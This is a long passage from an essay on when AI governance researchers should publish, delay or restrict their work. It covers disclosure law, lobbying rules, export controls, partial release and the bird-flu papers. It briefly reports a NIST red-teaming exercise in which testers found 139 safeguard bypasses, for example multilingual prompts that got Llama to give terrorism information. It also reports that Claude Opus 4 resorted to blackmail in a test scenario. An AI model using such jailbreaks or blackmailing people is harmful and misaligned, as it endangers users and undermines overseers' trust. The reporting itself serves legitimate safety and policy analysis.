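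The Academy has to publish much about its process. The Office of Research Integrity's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1997) reproduces the requirement that the Academy announce committee members' names and short biographies and let the public comment on them, before the appointments if practicable. The Academy must also try to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, or disclose the conflict promptly. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, it must also publish the written materials that outsiders present to the committee, minutes of the closed meetings and the final report. If the final report contains sensitive material, the Academy publishes an abbreviated version. It names the outside reviewers only after publication, so nobody can lobby them while they read the draft.

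A think tank could copy most of this without a law requiring it, by letting its experts argue in private and then publishing their names, their conflicts of interest, the evidence they received and their conclusions. The experts would lose the anonymity of the Chatham House Rule, but no one could attribute a half-formed remark to them. The model suits a months-long study better than an urgent warning to one official.

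### Lobbying limits for American charities

Many think tanks are charities, and American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby. Since 1976, most charities other than churches and private foundations have been able to choose a fixed spending cap in place of a vaguer rule against "substantial" lobbying. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets the cap on a sliding scale. A charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its charitable purposes may spend $225,000 on lobbying, plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million. For a charity with $3 million in qualifying expenditure, the cap is:

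$225,000 + 5% × ($3,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $300,000

This charity may spend no more than a quarter of its $300,000 annual lobbying cap, or $75,000, on grass-roots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. Political Law Briefing (2026) describes the same limits, so they were still in use in June 2026. A charity that goes over pays a 25% tax on the excess, so this one would owe $10,000 if it spent $340,000 on lobbying. According to the IRS, it would lose its tax exemption if its lobbying averaged more than 150% of the cap, or $450,000 a year, over four years.

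Much of what researchers tell officials does not count toward the cap. The 1990 regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a message to a legislator as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A memo telling a senator that inspectors never return to a data centre is not lobbying, but it would be if it also said the senator should support a pending bill on inspections. A detailed proposal that nobody has introduced also counts as specific legislation if the charity supports or opposes it.

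Contact about regulations does not count toward the cap because the tax rules define legislation as the work of legislatures, which do not include executive and administrative bodies. In one of the regulation's examples, a state passes a law on day care and an organization sends the responsible agency a complete set of draft rules. Sending the draft is not lobbying, even though the rules may affect parents and providers more than the law itself does. The chip researcher can likewise ask BIS to order second inspections without the request counting as lobbying.

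It is harder to tell whether advice about funding those inspections is lobbying. The regulation gives the example of an organization that urges a park authority to buy land. This is not lobbying, even though the authority will have to ask the legislature for the money. But if the organization gives the authority a draft budget to submit to the legislature, that is normally lobbying. By the same reasoning, the researcher can tell BIS that it needs more inspectors, but should be careful about writing the agency's budget request to Congress.

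A treaty that will need the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the President's representative begins to negotiate the American position with other countries. A charity that urges the State Department to adopt a particular red line in talks on such an AI treaty may therefore be lobbying, even if no senator has seen a draft.

A charity can recommend a bill without using up its lobbying cap if the recommendation is part of what the regulation calls nonpartisan analysis. The work may reach a firm conclusion, but it must present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own. It may not tell them to contact legislators. The charity can publish the work or present it to officials in person, but it may not direct it only to people interested in one side. A balanced study of an inspection bill could lose the exception if it went only to the bill's sponsors, so sending it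 to the whole committee would be safer.

Wide distribution also keeps the cost of producing a study from counting as lobbying if the charity later uses the study in a public campaign. In the regulation's example, a charity spends $5,000 on a balanced report about drug legislation, primarily for use in lobbying. It keeps copies at its office for anyone who asks, then mails the report to 10,000 people and urges them to contact their legislators. The cost of producing the report then counts as grass-roots lobbying, at least the part spent in the previous six months. If the charity had first sent the report to universities and newspapers and advertised it in its newsletter, only the cost of the mailing would have counted.

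Another exception covers technical advice that a legislative body requests in writing. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* sets out the conditions, which the charity regulation also adopts. The request must come in the name of the committee or other body, so a request from one senator or a member of the senator's staff does not qualify. The charity may give its opinion of a bill if the committee asks for that opinion or if the opinion relates directly to what the committee asked. The answer must be available to every member of the committee.

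Tax law therefore gives a charity some reason to publish work that supports a bill, or at least to share it with both sides. A private memo to one friendly legislator can still be legal, but it is more likely to count toward the charity's lobbying cap.

Other laws define lobbying differently. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 can require organizations whose staff lobby regularly to register. It covers contact with senior executive officials about regulations as well as bills.

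### When the government can restrict research

An American official cannot make a researcher's independent work secret just because it is alarming. Executive Order 13526, of December 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or commissioned it, and if its release threatens identifiable damage to national security. The chip researcher's analysis of company registers does not meet the first condition. BIS could still classify its own study that combines her serial numbers with its inspection plans, and she might never see it.

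A researcher would lose the freedom to publish her study if she wrote it under a contract that allowed the government to classify it, or if an official gave her classified information to work with. People with security clearances may also have to submit drafts for government review before publishing, sometimes long after they leave government. A researcher should settle these points before accepting a contract or a clearance, because she cannot withdraw from the obligations later.

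No American law automatically makes AI research secret in the way that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts certain information about nuclear weapon design. That law applies even if a private citizen works the information out from public sources. The government relied on it in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case several months later after a newspaper published similar information.

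Export controls can restrict unclassified information. They cover certain technical knowledge needed to develop, produce or use controlled goods, such as advanced chips. Sending this knowledge abroad counts as an export, and so does sharing it inside the United States with a foreign citizen who is not a permanent resident. Whether the sender needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's country and sometimes the recipient's identity.

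However, the regulations do not control unclassified information once its author has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting a document on an open website is enough to meet this test. BIS revised the rule in June 2016, effective that September. Two narrow exceptions cover some encryption software and files for making firearms. The controls work by limiting who receives knowledge, which is pointless once the knowledge is public, and requiring a licence to publish would also raise free speech problems.

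Sharing research privately can require a licence when publishing it would not, which can seem backwards. Suppose the chip researcher writes a technical appendix on how a chip could report its own location, using design details that no manufacturer has published. She may need a licence to email it only to a trusted engineer in Singapore, but she does not need one to put it online if she has the right to publish it. The rule also protects manuscripts that she sends to journal editors and reviewers and intends to make public, but not drafts that she means to keep private. This lack of protection also affected the plan to redact the research on H5N1 bird flu.

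Most governance research contains no controlled technology. A description of shell companies or inspection schedules does not explain how to make a chip, so its author can send it to foreign officials without a licence. The risk of sharing controlled technology is mainly in technical appendices and material from companies. If the information is dangerous, publishing it to avoid needing a licence would be a poor solution, because anyone could then read it.

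The table summarizes the likely position for the documents a researcher is most likely to produce.

| Document | Recipient | Likely disclosure | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memo, unrequested | US agency | Available on request, except for exempt parts | Whether evidence and advice are in separate documents |
| Analysis the agency requested | US agency | The agency can often withhold it for up to 25 years | Written request; any interest the author or funder has in the outcome |
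| Private memo | Member of Congress | Not available on request, but the office may publish or forward it | The office's plans; whether the memo supports specific legislation |
| Private memo | National Security Council | Usually closed until years after the president leaves office | Whether an agency also received a copy |
| Private memo | UK department | Depends on the public interest, or on a duty of confidence | Whether the policy is still in development; what the department promised |
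| Private memo | European Commission | Harder to withhold after the decision | Whether another exception applies, such as commercial interests |
| Paper for an official advisory committee | US agency | Open to public inspection | Whether the group gives joint advice |
| Evidence for a study | National Academy committee | Normally public | Whether any of it is exempt |
| Requested technical advice | Congressional committee | Available to every member of the committee | Whether the request is in writing and in the committee's name |
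| Commissioned study | US agency | Possibly classified | Contract terms on classification and publication |
| Unpublished technical appendix | Foreign colleague or official | Private, but possibly an export | Whether the technology needs a licence; whether the author intends to publish |

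## What is lost when research stays private

Most of the people who lose something when a memo stays private never learn that it exists. Researchers who keep their work private have a response to each of these losses, and some of the responses are good.

### Mistakes that stay in the memo

Suppose the chip researcher has confused two companies with similar names, so one of the resellers she accuses is innocent. If each competent reader has a 10% chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that at least one of *n* readers notices is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five officials reading a private memo and 99.5% for 50 readers of a public report. The formula for the unilateralist's curse has the same form, but here it helps if one person disagrees with everyone else.

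The figure for 50 readers is too optimistic because it treats readers as independent, when those with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a 19% chance that any one reader spots them, and half rest on an assumption that nearly everyone in the field shares, with a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but five readers now catch a flaw 35% of the time and 50 readers only 70%. Doubling the readership to 100 raises this to just 82%. A customs inspector or a company lawyer in Singapore would add more than another 50 think-tank analysts, and publishing lets such people read the work without being invited.

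Publishing a report does not guarantee that people will read it closely, either. If 1,000 people download it but only five check the company registers, the chance of catching the error falls back to about 41%. A private review by five paid specialists, each with a 30% chance of finding the error, would catch it 83% of the time, about as often as 17 ordinary readers who check the registers.

Some readers who notice a mistake never mention it. If only half of them tell the author, she hears about it 92% of the time with 50 readers and 23% with five. Readers of private memos are probably more likely to stay silent. An official who notices that a memo names the wrong company may stop trusting it without telling the author, while an outside critic can earn some credit by correcting a published report. A researcher can avoid much of this problem by paying reviewers from outside her own circle,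 but showing the memo to three colleagues is not enough.

In December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would fund outside research. According to the Office of Representative Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), they complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism. They asked NIST to award the funding transparently and hold recipients to the usual federal standards.

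In their quoted remarks, the members do not name any finding that turned out to be wrong. Much of the field's work was also already online, so their complaint was mainly that it lacked expert review, which posting a paper on a website does not provide. Researchers could also reply that officials make policy decisions faster than journals publish papers. The members themselves thought good tests of AI trustworthiness could take years to develop, but an official who must decide next month needs some analysis before then.

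Data & Society, a New York research institute, cited the congressional letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) and agreed that the field's tools and methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. The institute wanted NIST to build a consensus on better ones.

NIST's centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first test from its work with Scale AI, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, and Scale tested about 30 AI models.

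This is closer to what the committee asked for, though Scale keeps the data private so that AI models can't learn the answers in advance. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but as with other private research, outsiders can't check for mistakes, so catching a wrong answer depends on the reviewers Scale chose.

### Findings that others could have used

A public finding can help people its author has never heard of. NIST missed such an opportunity with a red-teaming exercise in October 2024, in which outside testers tried to make AI systems misbehave.

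*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers qualified for an exercise at CAMLIS, a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, first ran an online round with NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled attacked three language models in modest scenarios, such as getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. The organizers then drew testers for the CAMLIS exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Two teams attacked products from four companies and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, was useful as a guide to testing.

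Will Knight's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (*WIRED*, August 2025) first reported the story, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes it. The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's model Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Some of the categories in NIST's list were reportedly too vague to use.

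Participants have confirmed the basic facts. In *unofficial publication*, a post on a Williams College website, one of the testers says the group's report on the vulnerabilities never came out. The same tester's earlier post, *Red Teaming 2*, describes testing four systems with the other finalists and talking to staff from NIST and the White House science office. Alice Qian Zhang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who took part, told *WIRED* that the report could have shown others where NIST's framework does and does not work for red teaming. Kennedy and colleagues confirm the dates and the design, but call their government partner "undisclosed" and give no count of the flaws.

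The evidence about motive is much weaker. Unnamed people told *WIRED* that officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee, also unnamed, said such papers had been very difficult to release even under President Biden. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. The tester at Williams mentions only that it was January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. These explanations could all be partly true, and staff may also have run out of time before the change of government.

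Whatever the motive, some groups lost more than others. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four companies could learn about their models' weaknesses there. Other developers whose models might also be less careful in Gujarati learned nothing. People using NIST's list could have found out which categories to rewrite, but they learned nothing either. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing.

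Publishing the finding that a government framework has vague categories would not help anyone attack the systems. NIST could fairly argue for withholding the exact prompts of the 139 working attacks, because they would help people misuse the systems. This is especially true for Llama, because Meta cannot repair copies that users have already downloaded.

A similar dispute arose in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

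Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) prints his full argument, which was largely that others can't use research that stays private. He said the centre's published work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had helped American businesses avoid them, and that open findings gave later researchers something to build on.

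The ban was either incomplete or short, because on 23 July the centre and its British counterpart released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Kimi K3 is also a Chinese model, so the assessment's release is weak evidence that the government would publish an unflattering report on an American one.

Secrecy about rules can do more harm than secrecy about findings, because people have to act on rules. In August 2026 the White House agreed with leading AI companies on a voluntary framework that lets the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration showed the framework to the companies but did not plan to publish it. Only a handful of firms were involved. Companies that release their models for anyone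 to download were unsure whether they could submit them, and some feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" products from larger rivals.

### Influence that outsiders cannot trace

When advice stays private, outsiders also can't see who is giving it. lgonza and a co-author used Britain's lists of ministers' meetings to count who discussed AI with ministers from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found 314 such meetings, about five a week, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI. They counted 8.7 industry voices for every one from outside it. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total.

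The authors had some interest in showing how strong ControlAI's opposition was, because they have ties to the group. Their ratio depends on how they sorted the meetings. It implies about 244 voices from industry, compared with 28 from outside it. If each voice counts as one meeting, roughly 40 of the 314 meetings belong to neither group.

The records have larger gaps. They omit meetings with ministers' political advisers, informal contact and the daily work of companies' own lobbyists. They also omit most meetings with civil servants, where academics and think tanks do much of their briefing, so the true balance could be better or worse than 8.7 to 1. The records describe each meeting's purpose in only a few words and do not show whether the minister took anyone's advice. As the authors acknowledge, meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and some of Google's 37 meetings may have been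 about a new data centre rather than regulation.

Even so, the public learns more from these lists than it usually does about a private memo. In the United States, for example, President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and *Politico* reported that December that researchers at RAND, a large policy institute, had played a key part in it. The order required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarizes *Politico*'s other main claim, that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

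Open Philanthropy disclosed its funding of RAND. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. But the public could not see RAND's part in drafting Biden's executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND told *Politico* in reply that it exists to do research on important topics and share it.

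Nine months later, Senator Ted Cruz demanded a full account from Matheny in a letter posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024). The letter is hostile and accuses the Biden administration of using AI rules to censor speech. Cruz wrote that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, while *Politico* had reported "substantial" written drafts. The two accounts differ mainly on the scale of the work, and outsiders cannot tell which is right without seeing the drafts. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to name everyone there who had advised the government on the order.

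Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. He meant this as proof of undue influence, but it is also RAND's best defence, because anyone could have read and disputed the recommendations in the six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND had announced at the time that it was helping with the text, *Politico* would have had a smaller story. RAND might answer that no White House wants its advisers to disclose their role while it is still drafting. That would justify staying silent until the order was signed, but not waiting after that for a reporter to call.

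### Public trust and the Covid-19 advisers

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first met about the new coronavirus in January 2020. At first it did not publish its papers or its members' names. In March the government released some of the papers behind its decisions, but not the minutes. In April the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told a parliamentary committee that the names were secret on security advice, partly to protect members from lobbying. Later that month the *Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's political adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. People began to ask whether the government was following scientific advice, as it said, or influencing it.

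On 4 May the government published a list of SAGE members who had agreed to be named. The same day a former chief scientific adviser, David King, held the first meeting of a rival group, Independent SAGE, and streamed it online. The government released SAGE's minutes at the end of May and then published papers regularly.

The minutes showed at least one important error. On 16 March SAGE believed that British cases were doubling every five to six days. A week later it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Over two weeks, an epidemic grows about sixfold if it doubles every five and a half days, and sixteenfold if it doubles every three and a half. Earlier publication would have let more people check the slower estimate, but it might not have helped, because outsiders had no better access to hospital data than SAGE did.

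Openness brought bad criticism as well as good. When Imperial College London released the code behind its influential forecast of Covid deaths, some software engineers said it was too unreliable to use. Stephen Eglen, a researcher at Cambridge, then ran the code and reproduced the main results. Some scientists who became public figures also received threats.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which the government set up to examine its handling of the pandemic, favoured openness. Its first report, in July 2024, found that before the pandemic advisers had too little freedom to express dissent, faced too little outside challenge and often suffered from groupthink. In November 2025 it recommended that in future emergencies the UK's governments publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups as soon as possible, unless they have a good reason not to, such as national security or personal privacy.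 Its main criticism, however, was that ministers had done too little, too late.

Nobody has shown that publishing the papers made the public trust SAGE more. Lockdowns, deaths and political scandals all affected trust in the same months. The case is better evidence that people who learn about a secret from a newspaper will ask what else they haven't been told.

### Withholding out of self-interest

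An organization may also withhold a finding because it reflects badly on the organization. The clearest measurements come from medicine, where drug companies must give American regulators trial results even if they never publish them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the regulators' files on 74 trials with the medical journals. The regulators judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only three were reported as not positive.

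A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the antidepressant trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap was due to the companies and how much to journals rejecting dull results. Either way, doctors were writing prescriptions without the full evidence that regulators had. A private memo to an agency can likewise leave everyone else without the evidence the agency has.

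AI companies have similar incentives. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in a test scenario, and much of the press coverage treated this as a fault of that model. The next month Anthropic published tests in which other companies' models did the same. Competitors could have concluded that it was safer not to publish such results. The *Financial Times* had reported in April that Google DeepMind was delaying some generative AI papers by six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'.

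An unpublished result is not proof of concealment. Writing a paper takes weeks, and many internal results are too minor to be worth the trouble. Publishing some safety work would also help competitors build more capable models.

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to list four ways AI companies could obscure evidence of risk. A company can influence which research gets done, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust them, or avoid acknowledging the risk. The list does not measure how often AI companies do any of these things. But it shows a weakness in simply requiring companies to publish, because a company that expects bad results can decide not to run the test. The paper's seven groups of remedies therefore include making some experiments compulsory,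 along with protecting whistleblowers and moving risk assessments outside the company.

Think tanks have less money at stake, but they have these motives too. If the chip researcher's institute depends on donations from a server manufacturer, and one of the resellers is that manufacturer's distributor, the institute's director may sincerely come to believe that the researcher's report needs another six months of work.

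### Could the organization defend the secret in public?

Some government policies work only if they are secret, but citizens can't hold officials responsible for what they can't see. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, argued that officials may therefore keep a policy secret only if they justify the secrecy in public. For example, a town can debate whether its police should use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates.

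Thompson wanted officials to make this defence openly, not just imagine that they could. His argument applies less directly to think tanks, because they do not answer to voters. But they advise people who do, and they can at least publish a general rule about what they withhold and why. Some of the four usual reasons for secrecy are easier to defend than others.

A think tank can publicly defend some of what it does to keep its access to officials. Most people would accept that it keeps officials' confidences and publishes its own findings. It would find it harder to announce that it also drops findings that might annoy the offices it advises. If it believes its meetings do more good than the missing reports would, it can say so openly, and readers can then allow for the omissions when it praises an agency.

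Negotiation is an acceptable reason to keep research private while the talks last. If a researcher said publicly that she was withholding her estimate of the weakest terms BIS would accept until the talks ended, few people would object, because they would know what was missing and when to ask for it.

Hazard is easy to defend as a general reason for withholding research, but announcing a particular decision can be dangerous. If a researcher says that she has withheld a weakness in BIS's inspections, she tells smugglers where to look. Her institute can avoid this by publishing its rule for withholding research before it has anything to withhold. Someone independent, such as the staff of a congressional oversight committee, could then check in private that the institute follows the rule. This is weaker than defending each decision in public, because the public has to trust the checker.

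Vallance's explanation in April 2020 partly met Thompson's standard. He kept the members' names secret but gave Parliament his reasons, which people could then judge. The reasons did not hold up for long, since within a month most of the members had agreed to be named.

Avoiding embarrassment is almost never a good reason to withhold research. No director would sign a statement saying that the institute withheld a report because it made an agency look incompetent. The exception is when publication would embarrass private individuals. For example, the chip researcher can leave out evidence that a junior inspector was ill on the day of a visit, and say publicly that she omits personal details.

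The test is limited because people can give a false reason. An official who wants to hide a failure can cite national security, and the public may believe it. But the test can still work when nobody knows the true motive. NIST declined to explain why the red-teaming report never appeared, so that secret fails the test whether the cause was politics or a missed deadline.

The White House has been only partly open about its framework. President Trump's order of June 2026 said publicly that the process for deciding which models it covers might be classified, but it did not explain why excluded companies cannot read the rest of the framework. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the administration to release the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House did not respond to repeated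 requests for comment.

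## Releasing part of the work, or releasing it later

Most reasons for secrecy apply to only a few pages of a report, or last only a few months. The chip researcher's promise to the distributor's employee covers the serial numbers but not her argument about inspections, and the need to protect a negotiation passes once it ends. An author can then often use partial release, which means publishing some of the work, or publishing it later, while giving a fuller version to a limited group.

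### Six intermediate options

An author can publish a summary and put the sensitive evidence in a restricted annex, much as the National Academies publish an abbreviated version of a sensitive report. This works well when the hazard comes from specific data or when the author has made promises to sources. Readers can check the reasoning and the public evidence, but they have to trust the author about the annex. The arrangement fails if the summary reveals the secret, as the chip researcher's call for second visits would. It also fails if the summary claims more than the annex supports, and hardly anyone can compare the two to catch this. An outside reviewer could read both and sign a short public statement that they match.

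Redaction means cutting passages from an otherwise complete document. Authors may redact for the same reasons, and if they mark the cuts, readers can see which claims are missing evidence. Someone who has read the full text can also vouch for the cuts. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did this for a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. For a later Anthropic report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discloses that the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version. Redaction often fails because readers can guess the missing words from context. It can also fail for technical reasons. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over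 text that reporters could copy and paste.

An advance copy gives officials time to prepare for a report's publication. It also helps an author keep access to them, because officials dislike learning of a problem from a journalist, but a few days' notice does little to reduce a hazard. Once the report is out, readers can check everything except what changed after officials saw it. Officials may treat the notice as an invitation to negotiate the text, or use the time to get their own version out first. In July 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers its figures 24 hours early because the practice damaged public trust. A researcher can limit the problem by asking only for factual corrections and keeping a list of the changes she makes.

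An embargo with a fixed end suits negotiations and problems that officials can fix in a predictable time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before the team publishes the details. Once an embargo ends, readers can check everything, though some of it may be out of date. An embargo fails if someone leaks the work, if the author keeps moving the date, or if the date doesn't fit the problem. Ninety days is reasonable for a software company but too short for an agency that must hire inspectors.

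Publishing after the problem is fixed protects better against a hazard, because nobody can exploit the weakness by then. Outsiders can then check the original finding and whether the fix worked. But some problems never get fixed, and the agency at fault may be the one that decides when the fix is complete. A promise to wait for the fix would have kept Grunewald and Aird's 2023 paper on chip smuggling private for at least 20 months. It is safer to promise publication after the fix or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. In the chip-timing calculation, a firm date also made it worth trying a private briefing with a much less reliable bureau.

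Finally, an author can keep the whole work private and later prove that it existed on a particular date. In 1676 the scientist Robert Hooke published a jumble of letters, and two years later he revealed that they spelled out his law of springs in Latin. The modern equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The chip researcher would post the 64-character SHA-256 hash of her memo on a public page with a reliable date. If she changed a single comma in the memo, its hash would be completely different. When she releases the memo, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that this text existed on that date.

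A deposit is compatible with any reason for secrecy, because the hash reveals nothing about the content unless the file contains only a short, guessable sentence. An outsider could then hash likely sentences until one matches, so the author should add a long random string to such a file. Until the release, readers can check only that some file exists. Even after the release, the hash doesn't prove that BIS received the memo, so the researcher also needs a dated acknowledgement from the bureau. An author can cheat by depositing two opposite predictions and revealing only the one that came true. A public, numbered list of all deposits would discourage this.

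A deposit also helps nobody while it stays sealed. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent a sealed envelope to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He died that June, and the Academy opened the envelope only in 2000. It showed that he had anticipated important results about random processes that other mathematicians had since found on their own.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

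Most of these options give other people a restricted version, and those people need to know whom they may show it to. Cybersecurity teams use a standard system for this, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which British officials devised in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer attacks, maintains it. The current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022, according to the encyclopedia entry *System for classifying sensitive information*.

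| Label | Who may see the document | Possible use for the chip finding |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Named recipients, or the people at a meeting | Serial numbers for two enforcement officers |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | Private memo to BIS |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organization's clients who need to know | Warning to a firm that checks buyers for chip companies |
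| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | General notice to export-control specialists |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Public report |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the guidance for the first version, the sender of an email puts the label in the subject line and in the body, before the sensitive information. In a document, the label goes in the header and footer of every page. A recipient who wants to share the information more widely must get explicit permission from the source. For example, a BIS analyst who thinks customs officers should see the researcher's memo has to ask her first.

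People outside cybersecurity may be surprised that TLP:AMBER allows recipients to share a document with their clients, so that a consultancy could pass a memo with that label to a server manufacturer it advises. They may also misread "community" in TLP:GREEN, which means the cybersecurity and defence community unless the source defines it, according to *Traffic Light Protocol*, a copy of the current text. An AI governance researcher who uses TLP:GREEN should say which community she means.

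Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels cover who may read a document but not whether readers may name its author, so the researcher has to state that separately. If the restriction is temporary, she should also add a date, for example "TLP:AMBER+STRICT until 1 March 2027, then TLP:CLEAR". The protocol depends on good faith, and a label can't override a freedom of information request.

An organization can also use labels internally. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public to material that only one project team may see. Staff put the level at the start of document and channel names. They refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when both people know which model it is. METR also lists ways people slip up, such as putting confidential information in the name of a calendar event, which can appear on a screen outside the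 meeting room, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, which can let people work out the rest by elimination.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a related result. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

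The US government, which had funded both projects, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, would cooperate only if the government had a plan to give the full text to responsible scientists who needed it. Laboratories that monitored bird flu, for example, wanted to know which genetic changes to look for.

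No plan existed for sharing the full text only with qualified flu researchers. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified around the world, verify their identities, send them the text securely and stop them from passing it on. American law made this harder. Because the research had federal funding, officials worried that people could demand the full text under the Freedom of Information Act. The withheld methods might also lose the export-control exemption for research that authors intend to publish, so sending them to a foreign laboratory could require a licence. Countries where the virus was circulating, such as Indonesia and Vietnam, had supplied samples for flu research and had good reason to resent being left out.

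In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for discussion. The next month, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that it would be better to publish the full papers after a delay than redacted ones quickly, partly because nobody could set up a sharing system in time.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died from the virus. The board supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the organizers had arranged the agenda to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he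 obtained an export licence from the Dutch government.

The board reversed its recommendation partly because there was no channel for sharing the restricted details and partly because it found the revised papers less worrying. It had recommended a restricted version before anyone had worked out how to deliver it. Without a working channel, redaction keeps the details from the people who need them as well as from those who might misuse them. The recommendation also came late, after Fouchier had described his result in Malta and other scientists had seen the drafts.

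A working channel needs someone to decide who qualifies, a secure way to deliver the text, rules on passing it on, and a lawyer to confirm that the arrangement is legal. The chip researcher should set this up before she publishes a summary. If customs officers in Singapore need the serial numbers, she should first find out whether BIS can and will send them.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute publishes

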